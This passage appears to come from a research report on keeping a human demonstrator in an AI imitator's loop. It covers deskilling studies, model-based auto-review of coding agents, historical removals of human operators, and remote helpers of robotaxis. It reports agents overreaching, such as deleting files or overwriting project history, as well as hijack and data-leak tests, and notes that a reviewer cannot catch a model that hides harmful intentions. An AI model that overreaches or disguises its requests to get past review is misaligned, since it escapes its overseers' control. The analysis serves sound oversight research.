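Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients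 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The software may not have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload could explain the drop. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, calls the result a signal from a single study.

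A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations in the first phase, 31.5 per cent in the second and 30.0 per cent in the third. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

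The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. A demonstrator is more like the Polish doctors, because the imitator keeps working. But the doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves. Someone who answers a few queries a week gets much less practice, and neither study shows how much skill such a person would lose.

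### Rare dangerous cases

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30 per cent when one trial in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people mainly demand more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other items changes little. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention.

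Unlike someone who searches pictures all day, a demonstrator knows from each query exactly when to pay attention. But most queries may come from harmless disagreements between models. Queries where a wrong answer would be catastrophic could then be as rare as weapons in suitcases, and after hundreds of harmless ones the demonstrator may answer from habit. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, in which rare targets caused extra misses only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Participants learned from this feedback how rare the targets were. A demonstrator who never sees anything go wrong could also learn that dangerous queries are rare.

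The design does protect the demonstrator from relying too heavily on a model's suggestions. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports that as a model's markings became more accurate, people checked them less carefully and accepted more of its false alarms. The demonstrator chooses an action without seeing a suggestion from the imitator. An operator that displayed the top-ranked model's choice to save time would remove this protection.

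### How worse answers strengthen the case for dismissal

A query is worth only as much as the errors it prevents. Suppose the demonstrator gets ten queries a week, and in one query out of a thousand the imitator's own choice would cost the firm $1 million. A perfect demonstrator would save the firm an expected $10,000 a week, more than the standby cost of $8,400. With the 7 per cent miss rate from the laboratory, the expected saving is $9,300, which still covers the standby cost. With a 30 per cent miss rate, it is $7,000, and the firm would save money by closing the demonstrator's desk.

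The operator may have caused part of that decline by asking so rarely. If it now raises α so that the demonstrator gets five queries a week, the demonstrator prevents fewer losses and gets less practice, while wages stay the same. An accurate test of the demonstrator would then support dismissal, even though a demonstrator who had stayed in practice would have been worth keeping.

### Practice cases and rotation

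Practice cases can reduce misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people look for a letter T among similar shapes. One in ten of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T. When they mixed in 50 practice trials that always contained a T and gave feedback after each, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Airports already project images of weapons into scans of real bags to train and monitor screeners.

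Many other remedies have failed, including forced delays and showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in one series of seven attempts, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

In experiments by Becker and colleagues, practice helped only when the practice targets closely resembled the real ones. This is a problem for the imitator because it tends to consult the human about situations it has not encountered before. Bainbridge recognised the same problem in industrial plants, where nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended training people in general strategies.

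Practice adds little to the wage bill for a rarely consulted human, because the operator already pays for the idle time. In the experiment, a quarter of all trials, including practice trials, contained a target. To match that share, an operator would need only three or four dangerous practice cases a week at ten queries a week, but about 3,300 at 10,000 one-minute queries a week. At the higher rate, the demonstrator's seat is already busy 99 per cent of the time, so the operator would have to staff a second seat, which would double the wage bill. Somebody also has to write convincing cases and keep the practice answers out of the imitator's data, because those answers are not actions in the real job.

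Bainbridge also suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If a demonstrator took over an agent for one hour in eight, taking two minutes a step instead of the machine's two seconds, the agent would lose about 12 per cent of its output. Someone running 10,000 agents could hand over only one of them and lose almost no total output. The imitator can also learn from this work, since the human's actions are genuine, and Theorem 2 holds however often the human acts.

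Operators could also rotate people between the query desk and ordinary work of the same kind, such as serving travel clients directly. Rotation is cheap while such work exists. If autonomous rivals take over the trade, the operator has to pay for practice and recruit people who have never done the job. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

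Another idea is to make people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested this in an experiment with physicians and found that it did not improve their oversight. It may help to preserve diagnostic skill, but it takes extra time.

### Models that took over approvals

An operator can keep the query but send it to a model instead of a human. In 2026 the makers of two leading coding agents did this with approval requests that used to go to users.

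*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a second Codex agent decides whether to allow actions outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven refused cases, so the user had to deal with only three.

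OpenAI cites both safety and productivity. Frustrated users were switching to a mode without restrictions or writing rules that allowed whole classes of commands, and others were approving commands they didn't fully understand. A team of agents also "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar reasons for Claude Code's automated check. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

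The companies have published these error rates. "Overreach" means the agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by deleting files that seemed to be in the way.

| Who decided | Test | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex reviewer | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Codex reviewer | Synthetic attempts to hijack the agent | 0.7% |
| Claude Code check | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
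| Claude Code check | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |

The tests are too different to rank the two products. The 17 per cent figure comes from a small sample of real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to clean up some code, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The model misjudged what a particular person wanted, which is what the imitator's query is meant to find out. Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

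### What a stand-in does to the guarantee

Replacing the human with a model removes most of the delay and the need to keep someone on standby. If the model answers in five seconds instead of two minutes, an imitator that takes two-second steps and queries on 1 per cent of them is 2.5 per cent slower than its rival instead of 60 per cent.

But the stand-in's answers are not samples of the demonstrator's behaviour. In the example with models X, Y and Z, suppose that Z is the true model, α is 0.05, and a stand-in that behaves like X answers the queries. A single answer of A drops Z from the top set. The first query therefore has a 90 per cent chance of excluding the true model, because the stand-in picks A with that probability, compared with 20 per cent if the human answers.

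Theorem 2 no longer holds either, because its proof requires that the average inverse of the true model's weight not rise. With the stand-in, that average rises from 10 to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 2.5, or about 36. The operator can prevent this by not letting the imitator learn from the stand-in, but then the models continue to disagree, just as they would if the operator had dismissed the human. If the stand-in had answered every query from the start, the theorems could apply to it instead, but they would guarantee only that the system behaves like the stand-in.

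The imitator has already learned from the demonstrator's past answers, and its models still make different predictions, so looking up the most similar case in an archive of those answers adds no new evidence about what the human would do now. The archive helps only if it contains something the imitator wasn't trained on, such as the demonstrator's reasons.

A larger model may encode more information about people. If it predicts the demonstrator well, the operator could add it to the imitator's collection of models, and each human answer would then raise or lower its weight. Using it to replace the demonstrator means trusting it completely on the steps where other plausible models disagree.

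A stand-in trained on the same data as the imitator may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's test with paid testers suggests that even people and models can share errors. The automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked. The commands that the model missed were therefore also harder for people to catch, and two closely related models would probably share more errors. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model can make a harmful request look harmless.

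### What a human partner adds

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what people contribute by testing five models on 397 tasks, from rebooking flights to writing code. Each model worked alone and then with a partner who could supply information, correct drafts and authorise actions. With the partner, the average share of tasks solved rose by 8.4 percentage points. On 35 tasks that involved protected actions, the share without any unauthorised action rose by 26.9 points. This second measure covers only whether the agent got permission, so it doesn't capture whether the partner was wise to give it. The weakest model gained almost nothing from having a partner.

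With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the partner took between 20 and 52 per cent of the steps, depending on the type of task, so we can infer little from the benchmark about a human who answers one step in a thousand. More input sometimes did harm. When the partner volunteered information instead of waiting for questions, GPT-4.1 solved 27 more coding and research tasks but failed 13 that it had solved before, because the input came too early, repeated what GPT-4.1 already knew, or distracted it.

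The "human" partner was GPT-4.1 playing a role, so the benchmark is limited as evidence about people, but it is relevant to whether a model could replace them. GPT-4.1 solved 16.9 percentage points more tasks when its partner was another copy of GPT-4.1. The copy was no more capable, but it had information and authority that the agent lacked. A model that replaces the demonstrator can help in the same way only if the operator gives it information that the imitator doesn't have, and it would still have to predict what the demonstrator would do.

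### When the model is the better adviser

In some jobs, a model gives better answers than the human. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 74 per cent on written diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44 per cent and raised the share of cancers detected from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, without more false alarms.

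In Anthropic's test, the automated check also worked as well late in a session as at the start, while the testers got worse. Anthropic then examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The company did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

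These results do not hold for every task. Sánchez also describes a sepsis-detection model that performed poorly when outsiders tested it, though hospitals were already using it. Where correct answers exist, an operator can test the human and the model on the same cases and choose the better one. But the demonstrator also sets the standard for what the imitator may do. A more capable model may take actions that the demonstrator never would, and a higher diagnostic score does not show that those actions are safe. If an operator had good evidence that a model could safely settle the imitator's hardest cases, the operator could let that model do the whole job, unless running it at every step cost too much.

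Both coding products keep the user as a last resort. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An operator could likewise let a model answer most of the imitator's queries and send the demonstrator only those it couldn't settle. The demonstrator would then see perhaps a few cases in every 10,000 actions, all of them hard, and would have even less practice than before. If the operator also sent the demonstrator a random sample of the other queries, the demonstrator would get regular practice and the operator could see how often the model's answers differed from the demonstrator's.

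## When were human operators removed from earlier automated systems?

Employers have often had to decide whether to keep a person beside a machine that had taken over most of the work. Lift operators and telephone operators did routine work all day. Firemen on diesel locomotives and flight engineers had lost much of their routine work and stayed largely to keep watch and help, so they were more like a demonstrator on call. In 2006, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated ordinary trades and returned trading to the floor only if prices moved unusually fast, so the people there went from routine work to handling exceptions. Most of these jobs eventually disappeared, in one case nearly nine decades after the invention of a machine that could do the work.

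### Lift operators

Lift operators drove the car from floor to floor, greeted visitors and directed them to the right office. Automatic lifts existed by 1900, but Americans took about five more decades to feel comfortable in one, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Building owners could have saved the operators' wages earlier if passengers had trusted the machine.

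The economist James Bessen, whose work includes *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2015), found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator (World Economic Forum, *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*, 2017). Automation replaced only the operator's driving. Receptionists and security guards now greet and direct visitors (ECN, 2019).

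### Telephone operators

AT&T was the dominant US telephone company for most of the twentieth century. Callers originally told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected the lines by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting Strowger's calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) tries to explain why automation took so long.

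The telephone industry employed about 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, most of them young women. Manual switching cost AT&T more per customer as a network grew. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, and in large cities several operators might have to work together on one call. In 1917 the company's engineers expected machines to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent. In the small and medium-sized cities that switched to dialling before 1940, the number of operators fell by nearly half. People still had to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and the operators who remained were older on average. Feigenbaum and Gross take the age difference as a sign that the remaining work was harder.

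Early automatic telephone switching equipment was no cheaper or better than human operators. By the late 1910s it matched them on speed and accuracy, but operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. Dialling required new telephones, directories and billing methods, and the public had to learn to dial. In large cities, callers had always given the name of an exchange followed by a number, and a dial could not transmit a name. AT&T solved this by assigning letters to the digits on the dial.

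Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections delay automation. Each of the firm's activities consists of its own task and one task that all activities share, which here is call switching. Automating either task saves an amount s, and there is a further benefit b if both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic:

cost of an activity = 1 − s × (number of its tasks that are automated) − b (if both use the same technology)

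Suppose that s is 0.15 and b is 0.2.

| Other tasks | Call switching | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | 0.80 |
| Manual | Automatic | 0.85 |
| Automatic | Manual | 0.85 |
| Automatic | Automatic | 0.50 |

A firm that does everything by hand would raise its costs by automating call switching alone, so it waits until it can change the other tasks too. But if everything except call switching is already automatic, replacing the telephone operators cuts the cost from 0.85 to 0.50. Whoever runs an imitator is in the second situation, because everything around the demonstrator's answer is already software. The links between tasks that protected telephone operators for decades would therefore add to the pressure to remove the demonstrator.

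Once AT&T had a working system, it converted the largest markets first, because the savings grew roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the top 500. Britain and Australia both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so AT&T's position as a regulated private monopoly probably doesn't explain why conversion took so long.

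AT&T went ahead with dialling even though some customers resented having to dial their own calls and the operators' union opposed its executives at congressional hearings. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, a separate study of the workers, Feigenbaum and Gross found that employment did not fall among later generations of young women. But a decade later, women who were already operators when dialling arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

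### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, so the fireman's main task disappeared. The job survived because an early agreement put a fireman or helper on diesels. *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, published on okthepk.ca, quotes an estimate that the agreement would create about 700 jobs on locomotives that one man was already running alone. In 1943 and 1948 the unions asked for an additional person on some diesels, but government emergency boards refused. The 1948 board found no valid safety reason for a second fireman.

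By 1963 about 33,000 firemen were working on diesel freight and yard trains. The railways wanted to remove them, the unions threatened a national strike, and two presidential boards had failed to settle the dispute. In August Congress sent it to binding arbitration, which Time described as the first Congress had ever imposed in peacetime. The arbitrators issued their award on 26 November, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964). The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reports that they found almost all of these firemen "not necessary" and decided to eliminate 90 per cent of the jobs, with both union representatives dissenting.

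The railways had to make the cuts gradually, which delayed the savings. *Lac Megantic adds voices on crew size issue*, a notice from the present-day rail union SMART, describes the outcome as smaller payrolls for the companies and protection for existing workers. The unions challenged the award in court and lost, but the two sides were still in litigation after it had expired (*Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company*, D.C. Circuit, 1969).

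The arbitrators found that firemen were unnecessary, but a comparison of accidents with and without them would be stronger evidence about safety. Investigators made such a comparison for airline cockpits.

### Flight engineers

In the 1930s the airline Pan American began carrying a mechanic to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. Airlines argued in 1947 that domestic flights no longer needed this work. But the following year US regulators required a flight engineer on transport aircraft certified for a take-off weight of more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload and approved the DC-9 jet for two pilots, followed by the Boeing 737 in 1967.

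Pilots' unions kept a third person in some of these cockpits for years. United Airlines flew the 737 with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Pilots at another airline, Wien, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its 737 crews to two, and a presidential board didn't settle the dispute until 1979. The FAA then approved a new version of the DC-9 for two pilots, and the main pilots' union objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that an agreement in March 1981 to appoint a presidential task force averted a walkout.

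*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, July 1981) describes the arguments for and against a third crew member. Supporters wanted another pair of eyes to spot nearby aircraft, and someone to share the work when several things went wrong or a pilot fell ill. Opponents replied that automation had made the extra person unnecessary, and that someone with little to do would get bored and distract the pilots.

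The task force compared accidents on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

| Accident rate | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Crews of two appear much safer in the first row, but most of that gap came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three. The task force concluded that the two safety records were "statistically indistinguishable", but they could still have differed. Judging by the rates, there were only about 23 crew-related accidents with crews of two and 51 with crews of three, so the true rate per departure could have been nearly 40 per cent higher for crews of two, or only about half as high.

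Some evidence favoured keeping the third crew member. In near misses reported by crews of three who had time to react, the third member saw the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. Crews of two also seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often. But the reports were voluntary and unverified, and crews of three reported more near misses per departure, perhaps partly because three people notice more aircraft than two.

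McLucas and colleagues unanimously found that two pilots could fly the new DC-9 safely, and expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 if each passed its own certification. They also recommended better collision-avoidance equipment, fewer cockpit distractions and training for pilot incapacitation. These measures addressed dangers that supporters of the third crew member had raised.

Removing the flight engineer cut the cockpit crew from three to two. Two-person aircraft already made 42 per cent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980. The pilots' union ALPA says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that it changed its position only after testing showed that two pilots were enough. It now argues for keeping the second pilot.

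### Specialists on the stock exchange floor

Each stock on the NYSE had a specialist, a trader who ran its auction on the floor and was supposed to buy or sell when nobody else would. US rules long protected this system from faster rivals. Other markets generally couldn't complete a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, even if getting that price meant waiting for a person on the floor to respond.

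In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, ended this protection for prices that only a human could act on. The NYSE began offering fully automated trading at its displayed prices in October 2006. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) compares the market before and after.

| Stocks listed on the NYSE | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading done on the NYSE | 79.1% | 25.1% |
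| Average time to fill a small order on the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades a day on all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |

The exchange became 14 times faster but still lost most of its share of trading. By 2009 some rivals were responding in less than a thousandth of a second. Traders can choose a different market for every order, so the exchange could lose business immediately if they had to wait even briefly for a human.

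The NYSE kept a role for people on its trading floor in unusual conditions. From March 2006 it set "liquidity replenishment points" for each stock, limits above and below the last price. If the price moved quickly enough to reach one, automatic trading stopped for a few seconds and the market became an auction in which the specialist and floor brokers could step in. A cautious imitator's query to its demonstrator similarly returns control to a person in an unusual situation.

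In September 2008 the NYSE doubled how far a price could move before triggering a pause. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Proposed Rule Changes* (2008) records the exchange's argument that trading would not meet the "competitive needs" of its customers if the pauses came too often. The exchange did not estimate how many bad trades the narrower limits had prevented. The SEC let the change take effect without the usual 30-day wait. This is a close precedent for an operator that raises α because a rival never waits for a human. However, the NYSE had always intended the pauses to be rare, so frequent pauses could have meant that the original limits were too narrow.

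In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that only the NYSE had replenishment points. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that regulators suspected the crash became worse because trading slowed on one exchange while continuing normally on others. The NYSE believed the pauses had protected its customers, and pointed to the lack of erroneous trades on its market. Both views can be true, since a pause may protect customers on one exchange while leaving fewer buyers for orders on the others.

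Regulators responded by applying one set of limits to every market. They first worked with the exchanges to pause trading in individual stocks whose prices moved too far. In 2012 the SEC approved a market-wide system of price bands, and it expected exchanges to drop their own mechanisms to avoid unnecessary complexity. The NYSE's replenishment points were removed despite its objections, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*. The exchange removed the last of them in 2015, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2015). The NYSE added automatic "trading collars" at the same time. If the best price on offer is $25.01, for example, the computer won't fill a buy order at prices above $26.26, and it cancels any unfilled part.

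A fixed limit can replace human judgement here because regulators can define a dangerous trade in advance as one too far from the current price. Such a definition is much harder to write for an imitator that does many kinds of work.

The floor survived with a few hundred brokers instead of about 2,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*. When the NYSE closed it in March 2020 because of COVID-19, researchers could measure what the remaining people contributed. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew, compared with similar stocks that the closure didn't affect. The errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*. Other studies of the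 closure reached mixed results.

The NYSE's own research found that its floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day. Yet Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports that closing the floor caused no significant loss of market share. If customers stay even when they lose a human's useful contribution, competition gives the company little reason to pay for it. The NYSE reopened its floor anyway, so a company may keep people even if it would lose little business in the short term without them.

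### What sped removal up and what delayed it

| Job | How long removal took | Cost of the human | Effect on speed | Visibility of failures | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operator | About five decades before the public accepted automatic lifts | Wages for each lift | Small | Obvious to passengers | Passengers' distrust |
| Telephone operator | 30 years to begin at AT&T, 59 more to finish | More than half of AT&T's workforce | Large in big cities | Obvious to callers | Union and some customers |
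| Diesel fireman | At least 20 years | One member of a train crew | Small | Accidents are obvious, but a helper's part in preventing them is not | Threats of a national strike |
| Flight engineer | 13 years on United's 737s | One of three in the cockpit | Small | Officials investigate every accident | Strikes and arbitration |
| Exchange specialist | Three years for most of the change | Business lost to faster markets | Very large | Prices are public within seconds | A protective rule until 2005 |

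Human operators were removed fastest where waiting for them drove customers to a rival. The technology for automatic trading had existed for years, but the NYSE did not fully automate until it lost its legal protection. Firemen and flight engineers did not slow trains or aircraft, so their employers could keep them without losing customers to a faster service. Strong unions also delayed their removal. In both cases, the delay ended after outsiders examined whether the extra person was necessary.

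Operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce and their wages were a large expense, but the company took decades to replace them because their work was connected to so much else the company did. It replaced them first in the cities where doing so would save the most money.

Visible failures could either delay or hasten the removal of operators. Fear of an obvious accident probably helped lift operators keep their jobs, while careful accident records helped airlines justify a smaller crew. Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially as the exchange specialists differed from the others in several ways.

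On three of the four points, the imitator's demonstrator resembles the exchange specialist more than the fireman. The demonstrator costs far more per decision than the machine and slows it down. The few people answering queries for one company also have little power to organise, unlike firemen, who could threaten to stop a country's railways. On the fourth point, the demonstrator is worse placed than anyone in the table, because a weaker safety guarantee may produce no visible change until something goes badly wrong.

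### How far the comparison goes

The older cases suggest that removing a human isn't necessarily reckless. Dial telephones matched operators on speed and accuracy, and the cockpit data showed no clear loss of safety. Experts' unease was also an unreliable guide to risk. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots used to crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to crews of two saw no difference. The money needed to keep every flight engineer might have done more good if spent on collision-avoidance equipment.

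A telephone switch did one fixed task, connecting calls, and a failure usually affected one call or one exchange. A caller who got a wrong number could hang up and try again. An AI imitator can take any action in its repertoire, including some that nobody thought to test, and copies running the same models can make the same mistake everywhere. Its errors may also be irreversible by the time anybody notices them.

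The airlines also had far better evidence than an imitator's operator would have. Two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures before the task force reported, and because some airlines flew the 737 with two people and others with three, investigators could compare the two arrangements in service. An operator can't make that comparison for an imitator that has always had its demonstrator. The FAA also had to certify each new type of aircraft, while an imitator can meet a new kind of situation at any step without anybody deciding whether it still needs a human.

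Airlines also had stronger reasons to be careful. McLucas and colleagues argued that no airline would gain from dropping a crew member it needed, because accidents would frighten away passengers and could kill its own executives. This argument is weaker for a company whose system does harm that victims cannot trace to it or that is too large for it to pay for.

In most of these cases, the employer removed only some of the humans. Airliners kept two pilots after the flight engineer left, and trains kept their drivers. AT&T kept operators for difficult calls, and some traders still work on the exchange floor. Only the lift, which has the simplest task of the five, lost its last human operator. Reducing an imitator's demonstrators from three to two would be equivalent to removing the flight engineer, while dismissing the last demonstrator would be more like removing both pilots.

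These well-known cases may also be a biased sample, since people remember the lift operator because the job disappeared. According to Fox News, 32 other occupations from the 1950 census vanished because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete, which leaves more than 200 that survived in some form. But Bessen's count treats an occupation as surviving even if automation has removed most of its workers, as happened to telephone operators, so it is weak evidence of how often companies keep a human for exceptions.

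Reversals are also easy to overlook. ECN quotes Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, as saying that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans are underrated. If a company automates a job, runs into trouble and brings people back, nobody lists that job among the removals. A history that includes only completed removals will therefore tend to make removal look safer than it was.

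## What has happened to the remote helpers of driverless taxis?

Driverless taxis work more like the cautious imitator than any other system now in wide commercial use. The car handles ordinary driving alone, but when it detects a situation it can't interpret, it can request help from a person in a distant office and use the answer. Like the demonstrator, this remote helper gets involved with a particular car only when that car requests help, whereas the flight engineer and the diesel fireman sat beside their machines all day.

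### How a car asks for help

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, describes how remote help works at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. When a truck meets an unusual road closure, for example, it sends a request, and a specialist replies with information or advice. Aurora was answering Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies the same questions in February 2026.

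Motional, another of the seven, has its cars stop and propose a plan, which the helper approves or replaces. It can then train its software on these reviewed plans so that the cars need less help later. In 2022 about 90 per cent of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but by March 2026 the share was about 6 per cent. An imitator's queries should likewise shift away from the kinds of cases it has already learned.

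A helper has less authority than the demonstrator, whose answer is the action taken. The helper usually gives advice that the car may reject. In one example from Waymo's reply to the senator, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo's cars also keep making their own decisions while they wait for an answer, whereas the cautious imitator has to wait for the demonstrator. The company reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anybody answers.

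If no help comes, the cars look for a safe place to stop, a fallback that the imitator's mathematics leaves out. But the companies publish nothing like Theorem 2, which limits the chance that the true model ever drops out of the imitator's top set. Waymo checks before every software release that its cars refuse unsafe suggestions from remote helpers, but that test doesn't cover cases where a car should have asked for help and didn't.

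### Cars per helper at Cruise and Waymo

Cruise published unusually detailed figures in late 2023, about a month after a violent collision led it to ground its fleet. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, Cruise's cars received help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and one helper typically covered 15 to 20 cars. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wrote that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit" in reducing remote help much further, and that human review was useful in some situations.

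Vogt was responding to reports that the cars relied on a large hidden staff, but the arithmetic supports his remark. A helper with 15 to 20 such cars would be busy for between 30 and 80 per cent of a shift. If helpers and drivers both earn $30 an hour, a helper adds $1.50 to $2 to each car's hourly cost, while a driver would add $30. Halving the requests for help would save at most $1 per car per hour.

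In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per helper, more than twice as many as at Cruise. However, the 3,000 include cars that are charging, parked or under repair, while Cruise's ratio appears to cover only cars in service.

Waymo's mileage allows a fairer comparison with Cruise. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a car on the road averages 12 to 15 miles an hour, then 1,600 to 2,000 cars were driving at a typical moment, or 23 to 28 per helper. Waymo still seems to have used fewer people per car than Cruise, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

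The staffing figures are also a poor measure of how often the cars needed help. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people working without pause could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every three miles the fleet drove. Cruise's cars had a session every four to five miles. Waymo could therefore have been answering as many requests per mile as Cruise without needing all 70 people.

The ratio may have changed since February, when Waymo served six cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reports that Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas by September, but the company doesn't disclose exact fleet sizes. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile had fallen materially, and that it expected them to keep falling and staffing to change "accordingly".

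### Helpers abroad and slower connections

About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines. Waymo says its mix of local and foreign centres lets it provide service around the clock, but wages in the Philippines are also far lower than in the United States. Waymo keeps the most complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police, for a specialised team in the United States.

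The median time for a signal to travel one way between car and helper is about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the other companies' figures.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
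| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

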